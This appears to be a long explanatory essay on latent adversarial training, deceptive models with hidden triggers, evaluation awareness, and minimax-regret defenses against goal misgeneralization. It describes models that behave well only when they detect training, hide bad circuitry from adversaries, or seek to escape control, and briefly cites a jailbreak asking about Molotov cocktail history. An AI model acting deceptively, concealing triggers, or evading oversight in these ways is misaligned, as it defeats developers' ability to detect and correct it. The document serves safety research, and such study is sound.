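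The hypothesis is that the inputs that cause unforeseen failures produce internal activations this close to those of ordinary inputs. This is an empirical claim, and it may hold for some failures but not others.

An adversary that edits activations can also create states that no input would produce. Casper and colleagues count this as a strength because it lets training cover failures that a search over inputs would miss. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared it to a safety margin in construction, where engineers may design a building for five times the heaviest load they expect. The comparison works if the extra stress differs from the real stress only in being stronger. A model could resist large edits of one kind and still fail on an input that changes the activations in a different way.

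### How well the hypothesis has held up

Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier with LAT and tested it on 18 types of attack not used in training. LAT balanced accuracy on normal pictures and accuracy under attack better than ordinary adversarial training did, and by their summary measure its improvement was 68% greater. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, LAT's advantage was only 1.1%.

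Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse plain harmful requests and then tested it with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request to try to get past the refusal. This attack worked 14.3% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% of the time after a version that perturbed the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer) and the activations of later layers. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, for example by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and then how to make one.

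Other results show where the hypothesis fails. He and colleagues trained small classifiers and attacked them by adding ten tokens to the end of the input. On film reviews at least 100 tokens long, LAT cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 97% to 14%. On a password-checking task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, it cut the rate only from 92% to 88%. R2D2, which searches for actual attack text and trains on it, cut the rate on the password task to 4%. The small internal changes used in LAT evidently did not represent the effect of added text that was about as long as the original input.

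Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, found a similar gap between types of jailbreak. They scored how far models went along with harmful requests, giving more harmful answers higher scores. Targeted LAT lowered Qwen2.5's score from 15.8 to 6.4 when the requests were in other languages, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 when they were disguised as code. The activations for a translated request may well be close to those for the original, but those for a request disguised as code seem to be further away, or in a direction the adversary never tried.

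Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation. A targeted adversary finds one change that leads to one bad response, so the model keeps training against much the same failure. Their adversary has no target response. It learns 512 changes at an early layer, which are optimized to have strong and varied effects at a deeper layer. Training against this set brought the score for disguised requests down to 6.3. The 64 most varied changes worked as well as all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than number. The result also means that being close inside the model is not enough in practice, because the adversary also has to find the right direction.

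Some theory supports the hypothesis, but only for the very start of the network. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied training that perturbs the embeddings. They proved an upper limit on a model's error under attacks on its input, and showed that this limit falls as training allows larger perturbations to the embeddings. The proof covers simplified "linear" transformers that solve regression problems. It explains how training on changes inside a model can protect against changes to its input, but it does not cover abstract concepts, which a network would form only in later layers.

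Casper et al. got their best results for transformers by perturbing relatively early layers, and He et al. did best with layer 4 or layer 8, depending on the model. If abstraction were the main reason LAT works, later layers should be better places to intervene. Early layers could work better because training then has more subsequent layers in which to correct the change.

### What the argument assumes about goals

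Most of these tests concern refusals and classifications, so extending the argument to goals requires further assumptions. Whatever determines which goal the model pursues has to be present in the activations, at a layer the adversary can edit, and a change within the adversary's budget has to be enough to alter it. A deceptive model that checks whether it is still in training might meet these conditions, because its activations have to carry the result of the check. A CoinRun agent with a fixed habit of going right might not, because the habit could lie entirely in the weights, with nothing in the activations to switch from "go right" to "get the coin".

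The adversary could still change what such an agent perceives, but the formula keeps the correct output $y$ fixed while the activations change. Suppose an edit makes the agent's activations represent the coin as behind it. The agent ought to turn back, but training still scores it on the original level, where the correct move is to keep going. LAT could then teach the agent to ignore where the coin seems to be, which would strengthen the proxy goal.

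The problem doesn't arise when the right response is the same in every situation the edits might represent. A model should never deceive its overseer, whatever it perceives. LAT therefore fits Christiano's standard of acceptability better than it fits goal robustness in general, where the right action depends on the situation.

Sheshadri and colleagues also hypothesize that LAT can remove the circuitry behind unwanted behavior instead of just suppressing the behavior. They say their results support this but do not yet confirm it.

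### Jermyn's conditions

Jermyn expected LAT to work only under certain conditions, most of which limit the Surgeon, because it would otherwise always win. For example, if the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer toward that word, and the Agent can't prevent it. The Surgeon should therefore not edit the last few layers. Its edits should also be sparse, changing perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and no single change should be extreme. Limits that are too loose are easy to notice because the Agent never improves. Jermyn suggests finding suitable limits on small models and relaxing them as the Agent becomes more robust. Limits that are too tight could prevent the Surgeon from flipping the switch it is searching for.

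The Surgeon should also be simple enough for people to understand. Jermyn has in mind something like a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large amounts of random or malformed data to see what breaks. If the Surgeon were a large neural network, it might acquire its own goal and use its edits to train the Agent to share that goal and hide it from people.

Finally, LAT should begin early in training. Jermyn suspects that deception would first appear as a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. The Surgeon would have a good chance of finding this circuit. A model that had been deceptive for longer might have scrambled its internal workings, and Jermyn thinks LAT cannot make a model safe once it is robustly deceptive.

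Current practice meets only some of these conditions. The adversary is simple, since it just follows the slope of a loss, and an L2 budget limits the size of its edits. But that budget doesn't make the edits sparse, because the adversary can spread small changes across every activation in the layer. In a 32-layer model, an edit at layer 30 also comes close to the region that Jermyn wanted to rule out.

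The experiments differ most from Jermyn's proposal in when they apply LAT. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both applied it to language models that had already learned their abilities from large amounts of text. Their results show how well LAT repairs a trained model whose faults don't come from deceptive planning, but not whether it would stop deception from forming, which is the use Jermyn was most hopeful about.

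### Cost and stability

LAT takes much less computation than searching for attack text. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their method took nine times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that a typical LAT run takes 45 to 90 minutes, compared with 5 to 11 hours for training that perturbs only the embeddings. These figures are for a short final stage of training. A ninefold increase would add far more computation if developers followed Jermyn's advice and used LAT while a model was first acquiring its abilities.

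He et al. estimate that the adversary's search, at eight inner steps, takes about two-thirds of the computation in LAT. They reduced this by running the search on a copy of the model without the quarter of its internal neurons that mattered least to the loss, then applying the resulting edits to the full model. They also trained only a small add-on to the network and left the original weights unchanged. Together these measures cut computation per step by 29.6% on average, but they weakened the defense. On film reviews, the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% after full LAT.

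LAT can also make a model less useful. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 refused 10% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Targeted LAT raised this to 38%, and their more varied adversary raised it to 20%. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with their own method, which adjusts activations while the model is in use. LAT achieved greater safety on three of four models. On the fourth, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's general usefulness much more.

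Training can also be unstable. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the data, the layers and the budget, and that they had to mix in ordinary training on harmless prompts to keep training stable. Training became unstable when they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, and they left the combination for later work.

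## The objection that only behavior on reachable states is trained

Cheaper searches and more varied attacks widen the range of internal states that LAT covers, but the loss still measures only what comes out of the network. The skeptics' main objection starts there:

1. The training signal depends only on the model's outputs in the conditions that training applies.
2. More than one internal goal gives the same outputs in all of those conditions.
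3. Models with those goals therefore have the same loss.
4. So the loss can't settle which of the goals a model ends up with. The training process's own tendencies settle it, including the weights it starts from and which solutions it reaches most easily.

In ordinary training, a condition is an input $x$. In LAT, it is a pair $(x,\delta)$, an input together with an edit to the activations. Let $\pi_A(x,\delta)$ and $\pi_B(x,\delta)$ be the outputs of two models. If

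$$\pi_A(x,\delta)=\pi_B(x,\delta)\quad\text{for every training input } x \text{ and every } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,$$

then the worst loss the adversary can cause is the same for both models on every example, and so is the average. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives ordinary training. A larger budget makes the premise harder to satisfy, but the conclusion still follows whenever two models do satisfy it.

The larger budget still helps. An edit that flips a dormant switch for bad behavior distinguishes a model that has the switch from one that doesn't, so the objection then applies only to models that also behave the same under every permitted edit.

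The objection also proves less than it may seem to. The theorem on ambiguous training environments in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes a training method that might produce any agent that is fully capable in training. Real training is more selective because optimization algorithms tend to favor solutions with specific properties, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls "implicit bias." If this bias happened to favor the intended goal, training could succeed even though the loss did not require that goal. Optimists need a reason to expect this, and the CoinRun agent's preference for going right is a small piece of evidence against it.

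The first premise would not apply to Hubinger's overseer, which would penalize a model for what it finds inside. But it is unclear whether anyone can detect a goal that way. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from each network which task it had learned. The classifiers failed, which the paper attributes to the many different ways a network can realize the same goal. This is weak evidence that goals can't be detected. The weights of such a small network fully determine what it does, so a better method might recover the task. The result does show that a goal need not be obvious from inspecting a network.

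### A toy example

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose a model contains a switch that reads a single activation $s$ and causes harm once $s$ passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{Harm} = w\cdot\max(0,\; s-\tau).$$

The weight $w$ sets how fast the harm grows once $s$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. At the start, $w=10$ and $\tau=1$. Normal inputs give $s=0$ and cause no harm. The trigger gives $s=5$ and causes a harm of $10\times(5-1)=40$.

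Training on normal inputs never changes this switch. When $s=0$, a small change to $w$ or $\tau$ leaves the harm at zero, so the gradient (the slope that determines which way training adjusts each number) is also zero.

If an adversary now raises $s$ to 2 on normal inputs, the harm becomes 10, and training can remove it in two ways. Lowering $w$ to zero would disconnect the switch and make every value of $s$ harmless. Raising $\tau$ to 2 would remove the harm only for values of $s$ the adversary can reach, leaving larger values harmful.

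Gradient descent mostly does the latter. At the start, the harm is ten times as sensitive to $\tau$ as to $w$, so if both have the same learning rate, $\tau$ moves ten times as fast. With very small steps,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-(s-\tau),\qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt}=w,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Bigl[w^2-(s-\tau)^2\Bigr]=-2w(s-\tau)+2w(s-\tau)=0.$$

The quantity in brackets stays at its initial value of $100-1=99$. The harm under attack reaches zero when $\tau=2$ and $w=\sqrt{99}\approx 9.95$. The real trigger still gives $s=5$, so it still causes harm of about 30, three-quarters of the original amount, even though the adversary can no longer find any.

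| Training | Final $\tau$ | Final $w$ | Harm at $s=5$ | Harm at $s=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Attack raises $s$ to 2 | 2 | 9.95 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Attack raises $s$ to 5 | 5 | 9.17 | 0 | 9.2 |

Conserved quantities like this one also appear in real networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves a related invariance for deep networks trained with infinitely small steps, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyzes a two-factor model that preserves $x^2-y^2$, the same form as here. Finite steps break the conservation, but only slightly here. With a step size of 0.01, training takes about ten steps and the final $w$ is about 0.05% lower.

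The conserved quantity makes the outcome depend on the starting point. If $w$ had started at 0.5 instead of 10, the same attack would have brought $w$ to zero before $\tau$ reached 2, and the trigger would have become harmless. The same would happen if training could adjust only $w$. In each case the loss under attack ends at zero, so a developer looking only at the loss couldn't tell whether training had disconnected the switch or moved it.

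Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, would also change the result. Once the attack causes no harm, nothing in the loss counteracts decay on $w$, so decay would gradually bring $w$ to zero and disable the trigger. But this would happen without an adversary too, since training on normal inputs doesn't change $w$ either. Decay is also slow. If each update shrinks $w$ by one part in 100,000, going from 9.95 to 0.1 takes about 460,000 updates, and one of the LAT methods described earlier makes only 120. Decay also works only on weights that the model doesn't otherwise need. If Christiano is right that a competent betrayal would draw on a model's ordinary skills, the model would need much of what $w$ stands for in its normal tasks, and the loss would preserve it.

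### Real states beyond the budget

In the toy example, a budget of 2 fails because the trigger produces a state outside it. Raising the budget to 5 covers that trigger but not an input that gives $s=6$. Developers therefore need to know how large the relevant activations can get on real inputs, and in language models some get very large.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the source of the largest activations. In a small version of Llama 3.2, one component in an early layer takes in 2,048 numbers for each token. For the first token of a random sequence, one of these numbers was about 8.8 and all the others were below 2 in size. When that number is high, the component's output contains activations of up to about 400. When the researchers fed the component random numbers, the huge activations appeared if the largest number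 was in that same position, but not if it was in other positions. They also proved that once the number in that position is large, the output grows roughly with its square.

An adversary could get this effect by changing one number in the component's input by about 8. Editing the output instead would take a change of about 400, which is 200 times the budget of 2.0 that one LAT method uses. So how much an adversary can do with a given budget can depend heavily on where in the network it makes the edit.

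Such extremes are common. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), these rare activations are often at least 10,000 times the median. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a maximum of about 6,000 in a GPT model and finds that the maximum grows with model size in three families of language models. This complicates Jermyn's suggestion of working out the Surgeon's limits on small models, because the same limits may cover less of a large model's range.

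Nobody has shown that a trigger for bad behavior would produce such huge activations. These activations mostly occur at the first token or at tokens with little meaning, and they seem to work like fixed constants in the model's calculations. They do show that ordinary text can put a model in states far outside a small perturbation budget.

A commenter on Jermyn's proposal pointed out a problem with limiting the Surgeon to small changes in each activation. Suppose one activation is very large whenever the model has been given the factors of RSA-2048 and tiny otherwise. The Surgeon couldn't set this activation high enough directly, so it would have to make small changes to the many activations that feed into it. If the only way to do that is to imitate the factors themselves, the Surgeon would still have to factor the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that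 the Surgeon could make one large edit or many small ones.

The L2 budgets in current use allow this. With a budget of 2.0, a perturbation can add 2 to a single activation, or about 0.03 to each of 4,096 activations. But adding 2 is not enough if the trigger adds 5.

Jermyn agreed and wanted to derive the cap from the model's weights, so that the Surgeon could change activations as much as the network itself could. In the worst case, with inputs and weights all equal to 1, each layer multiplies the activations by its number of neurons. A tighter cap is the product of the layers' largest eigenvalues, each of which is roughly the most that its layer can stretch an input. Either cap would deal with the large trigger, but both are very loose. If each of 32 layers could stretch its input threefold, the cap would be about $2\times10^{15}$. With a cap that high, the Surgeon would always win, which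 is what Jermyn had introduced limits to prevent. Jermyn also suggested penalizing the Surgeon for the size of its edits instead of setting a hard limit, which would let it make a large edit when the resulting failure was bad enough.

### Perturbed states that no input produces

The budget can also be too wide and include states the model will never be in. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied this for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. A model accepts only a limited number of prompts, and each puts it in one exact internal state, so those states are isolated points in a continuous space. Under realistic assumptions, a steered state has zero probability of matching any of them. Even if someone chooses the vector to produce a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

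The researchers also looked for matches in three small language models. Their search recovered the original prompt from natural activations every time. For steered activations it found no match even at the first token, and the closest natural state usually belonged to the original, unsteered prompt.

The counting argument applies equally to the edits in LAT, but LAT doesn't need its edited states to match natural ones exactly. It only needs real failures to lie within its perturbation budget. Mishra and colleagues don't determine how close steered states come to natural ones.

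A model could learn to treat the two kinds of state differently. Suppose that in the toy example the real trigger also raises a second activation, $q$, from 0 to 1, while the adversary raises only $s$. Training could then make the switch work only when $q=1$. The attack would cause no harm at any strength, even though the real trigger would still cause harm of 40. An adversary that also edited $q$ would expose this. But in a large model, real inputs change thousands of activations together, and an edit that reproduces all of these joint changes may be much harder to find than one that flips a single switch.

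Robustness to one kind of change can imply little about robustness to another. Mishra and colleagues tried a simple text attack on a LAT-trained version of Llama 3. It never succeeded, though it worked on the original model 93% of the time. But when they steered the LAT-trained model away from refusing, they succeeded 91% of the time. Someone who can only send text can't steer a model, so this is little evidence about the risk from ordinary users. It does show that the model's refusals still depended on an internal state that an edit could override.

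### Internals that the adversary cannot read

Another commenter asked Jermyn why LAT wouldn't push a model to encrypt its internal workings. If the adversary can't tell which activations control the bad behavior, its edits won't trigger that behavior, and the loss will be low. Someone else replied that a model could do this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. A deliberate plan would require that, but training can push a model toward encryption without one. In the toy example, the gradient moves the switch's threshold past the end of the budget because that reduces the loss fastest, even though nothing in the model intends to protect the switch.

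Jermyn accepted that LAT makes a model's internals harder to attack, and wondered how easily training would find an encrypted solution compared with one that was "actually robust". The commenter replied that "encrypted" might mean only that the bad circuit was slightly beyond what the Surgeon could identify, in which case training would move the model away only from deception that was easy to find. Jermyn agreed that this can certainly happen. A Surgeon can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, and Jermyn's central question is whether one can be powerful enough to find the bad circuit and still lose to a model that does what people want.

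That question has no general answer yet. One reader proposed training the Surgeon in step with the model so that the Surgeon stays ahead. The reader also pointed out that LAT relies on deception arising gradually, with small and clumsy versions first. Jermyn agreed that this is an assumption, and thought a model assembled from already trained parts might become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch.

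Carlsmith's distinction between training on a detection method and validating with it also applies to attacks. Developers who train against every attack they know select directly for models that pass those attacks. If they keep some attacks out of training and use them only to check the result, they are more likely to find a switch that training has moved out of reach rather than removed. Carlsmith thinks repeated checking can also select for models that hide their scheming, but much more slowly.

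### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

The unreachable states discussed so far are ones that an adversary doesn't know how to produce. Carlsmith is more concerned with states that developers could produce but that are too dangerous to produce. Carlsmith considers an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance of succeeding at something catastrophic, such as escaping human control. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, so good behavior has to carry over to the dangerous ones on the first attempt. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

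Two goals that differ only on dangerous inputs will always have the same loss in training, however thoroughly developers search the safe ones. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems improve. A system extremely good at manipulating people may be dangerous to talk to at length, and one extremely good at hacking may be dangerous to run on most existing networks. If good behavior carries over from safe inputs to dangerous ones the first time, it will still have to carry over to each new set of dangerous inputs, although every success is some evidence that the method works.

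Carlsmith doesn't regard the step as hopeless. People are often rightly confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system can press a button to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but never let it interact with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can still leave fans of some other teams out of training and test the system on them. If it never presses the button in those tests, there is little reason to expect it to do so with Dolphins fans.

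This reasoning holds only if the system is not trying to mislead its developers and the new situation resembles the shifts they have already tried. A first real opportunity to take power might not resemble those shifts, because being real makes it both dangerous and different from every earlier test.

### Do more conditions leave fewer goals that fit?

Optimists can answer that each new training situation where the remaining candidate goals would lead to different behavior rules some of them out, until those left may all be close to the intended goal.

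In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give this reply some mathematical support. They consider an agent that correctly understands the effects of its choices in training and picks the best one, and they calculate what its behavior there implies about its choices elsewhere. Observing the agent in several environments gives tighter limits on those choices than observing it in one.

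One of their examples is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Developers want to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The system's preference for B over A can range from $-1$ to $1$, and a positive number means it predicts that B will work better. Its behavior in training narrows the range to between $-0.4$ and $0.8$, but that doesn't settle which treatment it will choose.

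Those figures assume that the system pursues the outcome its developers measure. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with its own internal idea of health. If that idea agrees with the measured outcome at least 90% of the time when the measurement indicates good health, the range widens to between $-0.64$ and $0.82$. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the range goes back to the full $-1$ to $1$, so the training record rules out nothing. The same happens if the environment changes in a way that observers can't specify at all.

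More conditions therefore help most when the model's goal is already known to be close to the intended one, which is the point in dispute. They also help only if the two goals lead to different behavior in those conditions, so a million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall would not have helped. Theorems on minimax regret are relevant to whether an adversary can find levels where the behavior differs. The reply works well against ordinary proxies, which cause visibly wrong behavior in situations that developers can build, but badly against a deceptive goal, because a model with such a goal behaves well in every condition that it identifies as training.

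### Can an internal change imitate a belief?

LAT might work on such a model by changing the model's representation of its situation. If a deceptive model behaves well because it represents itself as being in training, an adversary could edit its activations to represent "I am deployed" and see what it does.

Language models do have something for the adversary to edit. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find the direction in which a model's activations differed when it was told it was talking to a real user rather than an AI evaluator. Given an ordinary user request and a test question, they could use this direction to identify which was which more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by guessing. The requests and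 test questions also differ in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

Heidari and colleagues also tested whether moving the activations changed what four of the models said. Another model scored how clearly the answers showed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering toward the evaluation side raised the average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Steering toward the deployment side, which is what LAT would need, had no consistent effect, but the scores were already close to zero and could barely fall. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction between evaluation and deployment was present before any training in how to behave as an assistant. LAT at the end of training would therefore be applied to a model that could already tell the two situations apart to some extent.

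A result from Anthropic is closer to what optimists have in mind. Mishra and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but that unsafe behavior increased when researchers steered the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. In one trial, the rate of misaligned behavior reached 8%. An internal edit can therefore expose behavior that normal tests miss, and training could then target that behavior. But strong edits can also damage a model in other ways, so an increase in bad behavior doesn't prove that the edit revealed what the model would do in real use.

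Carlsmith compares the best version of this idea to giving a model convincing hallucinations. It could spare developers much of the work of building a fake environment detailed enough to fool a very capable system. Even adding random noise to a model's activations might reveal something. But Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on this approach.

The edit is difficult because it may have to imitate several beliefs at once. A deceptive model might need to represent that it is deployed, that nobody is watching, that a particular plan would work and that no better opportunity is coming. A single direction for "deployment" might change only the first of these. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made some models produce empty or broken answers, which limits how large an edit an adversary can make. The direction they found barely predicted which individual answers would mention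 a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model, so researchers may be able to find and move a representation without knowing when the model uses it.

So this reply works if deception is controlled by a simple switch tied to a simple belief, as Jermyn expected of early deception. It is much less convincing if a model's decision to misbehave depends on a detailed and consistent picture of its circumstances.

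### What if the model behaves well in every possible condition?

The last reply is that a goal isn't a problem if it never leads to bad behavior under any condition, and this is correct. The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies only if there is at least one situation outside training in which the two goals lead to very different results. If training covered every situation, no such situation would exist, and the remaining disagreement would be about what to call the model's goal.

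Carlsmith makes the requirement more realistic by asking only that a system behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, rather than on every conceivable one. In the toy example, if no real input ever raised $s$ above 5, training with an attack of 5 would be enough, even though $s=6$ would still cause harm.

But nobody can confirm that training has covered everything the model will meet, so developers can't tell whether they have achieved the success the reply describes. A low loss against one adversary shows that this adversary found little, but it could have missed a failure like the one in Christiano's RSA-2048 example.

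It also applies only to the model as it stands. Carlsmith recommends keeping a system's abilities fixed while moving it from safe inputs to dangerous ones, because new abilities are likely to change how it makes decisions in ways that are harder to predict. Even routine further training could matter. After an attack of 5, the toy model still has a switch with $w\approx 9.17$ and a threshold of 5. If later training for an unrelated purpose lowered the threshold to 1, the original trigger would cause harm of about 37, but the loss on normal inputs would not change.

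## Can an adversary find the situations in which two goals differ?

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun already suspected which proxy the agent had learned. Developers who don't suspect a particular proxy can vary the training situations widely and hope that some expose any proxy the agent has learned.

Shah and colleagues found that fairly little variety in training can be enough. Their CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and afterward they collected it wherever it was. In another game, agents gathered apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so valuing shields for their own sake had barely reduced these agents' reward during training. Agents trained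 on 100-step episodes also met periods without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps of the test.

It is hard to know what to vary, because training always holds many features of the world fixed without anyone deciding that it should. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user, when it should have learned to arrange meetings wherever the user preferred. People miss such features even in simple tasks. One skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. An adversary could take over the search, but nobody knows what the proxy is, so the adversary would need something else to look for.

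### Regret and distinguishing levels

The most direct test of this idea is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues. Their adversary looks for situations where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most that any agent could get there. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret where the proxy leads it away from the intended goal, so the adversary can find those situations without knowing what the proxy is.

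Let $\theta$ be a level, meaning one particular situation such as a maze layout, and let $\pi$ be the agent's policy. The return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward the policy can expect in that level under the intended goal $R$, with later rewards counting slightly less. For the theory, the returns run from 0 to 1. The regret is then

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

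A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In the dangerous case, $C$-distinguishing levels are rare in training ($\alpha$ close to 0) but make up most of deployment ($\beta$ close to 1).

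Minimizing an agent's worst-case regret has the same min-max form as the adversarial training of image classifiers, except that the adversary chooses whole levels instead of pixel changes. It matters that the adversary seeks regret and not just a low return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimized the return. With most training distributions, about 80% of the mazes it collected had no path to the reward, compared with about 18% of the mazes from the usual random generator. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. An adversary that seeks regret avoids unsolvable mazes because no agent could do any better in them, which makes their regret zero.

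### What the theorems guarantee

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. No real training run finds the exact maximum, so suppose it finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of the policies that could result pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and has

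$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})-\beta C,$$

where $\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}$ is the distribution of levels in deployment. The proof constructs such a policy. It always does what is best for the proxy, which costs it nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on any other. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

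The alternative is to minimize regret against an adversary that may choose any distribution $\Lambda$ over the available levels:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over $\Lambda$. The second theorem is that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}})-\varepsilon$$

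for any deployment distribution over the same levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could play each one perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ whatever distribution it faces.

Suppose training gets within $\varepsilon=0.01$ of the best result, 1 in 200 training levels ($\alpha=0.005$) and 95% of deployment levels ($\beta=0.95$) are distinguishing, and following the proxy can lose more than $C=0.8$ on each distinguishing level. A policy that follows the proxy loses at most 0.005 on average in training, so ordinary training may produce it. In deployment, it would lose more than $0.95\times0.8=0.76$ out of a possible 1. With minimax regret and the same tolerance, the loss in deployment is at most 0.01.

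The first theorem shows only that the bad policy is possible. Whether training produces it depends on the training process's biases. More distinguishing levels would also help. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.0125, a policy that loses more than 0.8 on each of them loses more than 0.01 on average, so it no longer qualifies. But a policy that fails on only a few of those levels could still qualify.

Even a regret of 0.01 may not be harmless, since it could mean losing a hundredth of the reward every time or all of it one time in a hundred. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that comparing an agent only with the best possible performance cannot separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose also comparing it with the value people would have had if nobody had deployed it. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 and leaving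 the agent switched off is worth 0.995, a policy with a regret of 0.01 is worse than no agent at all. That alone doesn't make the policy catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase can also be worse than no robot. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second, much lower reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want.

The proof of the second theorem doesn't use the proxy, so it covers every proxy, including ones nobody has thought of, as the optimistic view requires. But it assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret. If the adversary can fall short of the maximum by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. A small $\eta$ matters little, but an adversary that has never come across a distinguishing level could miss a regret of 0.8 or more, which would make the guarantee nearly worthless. Abdel Sadek and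 colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible shift is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret, so any other method that achieved this much robustness would also have to solve the minimax regret problem.

The theorem also assumes that the policy observes everything relevant about its level. If two levels look the same but need opposite moves, no policy can avoid regret on both. Worst-case regret then has a floor, and training gives the agent no incentive to improve on levels where its regret is already below that floor. If the floor is 0.3 for the adversary's worst distribution and zero for the deployment levels, the largest shortfall the theorem allows rises from 0.01 to 0.31. A refined objective can address this, but the simple guarantee would rarely apply to systems that act in the real world, because they will rarely observe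 everything relevant.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions in three small worlds. Each is a 13-by-13 grid with random walls, where a mouse has at most 128 steps to earn its reward.

| World | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
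| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The researchers compared ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, with two adversaries. The first, PLR$^\perp$ (robust prioritized level replay), stores the 4,096 levels with the highest regret it has found, trains the agent on them, and regularly samples new levels to see whether any belong in the store. The second, ACCEL, does the same but also makes copies of stored levels with 12 small edits each. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn a usual level into a distinguishing one.

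The researchers gave each adversary one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return on that level. The exact version computes the best possible return with a separate program that nobody would have outside a small maze. This program finds the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting things.

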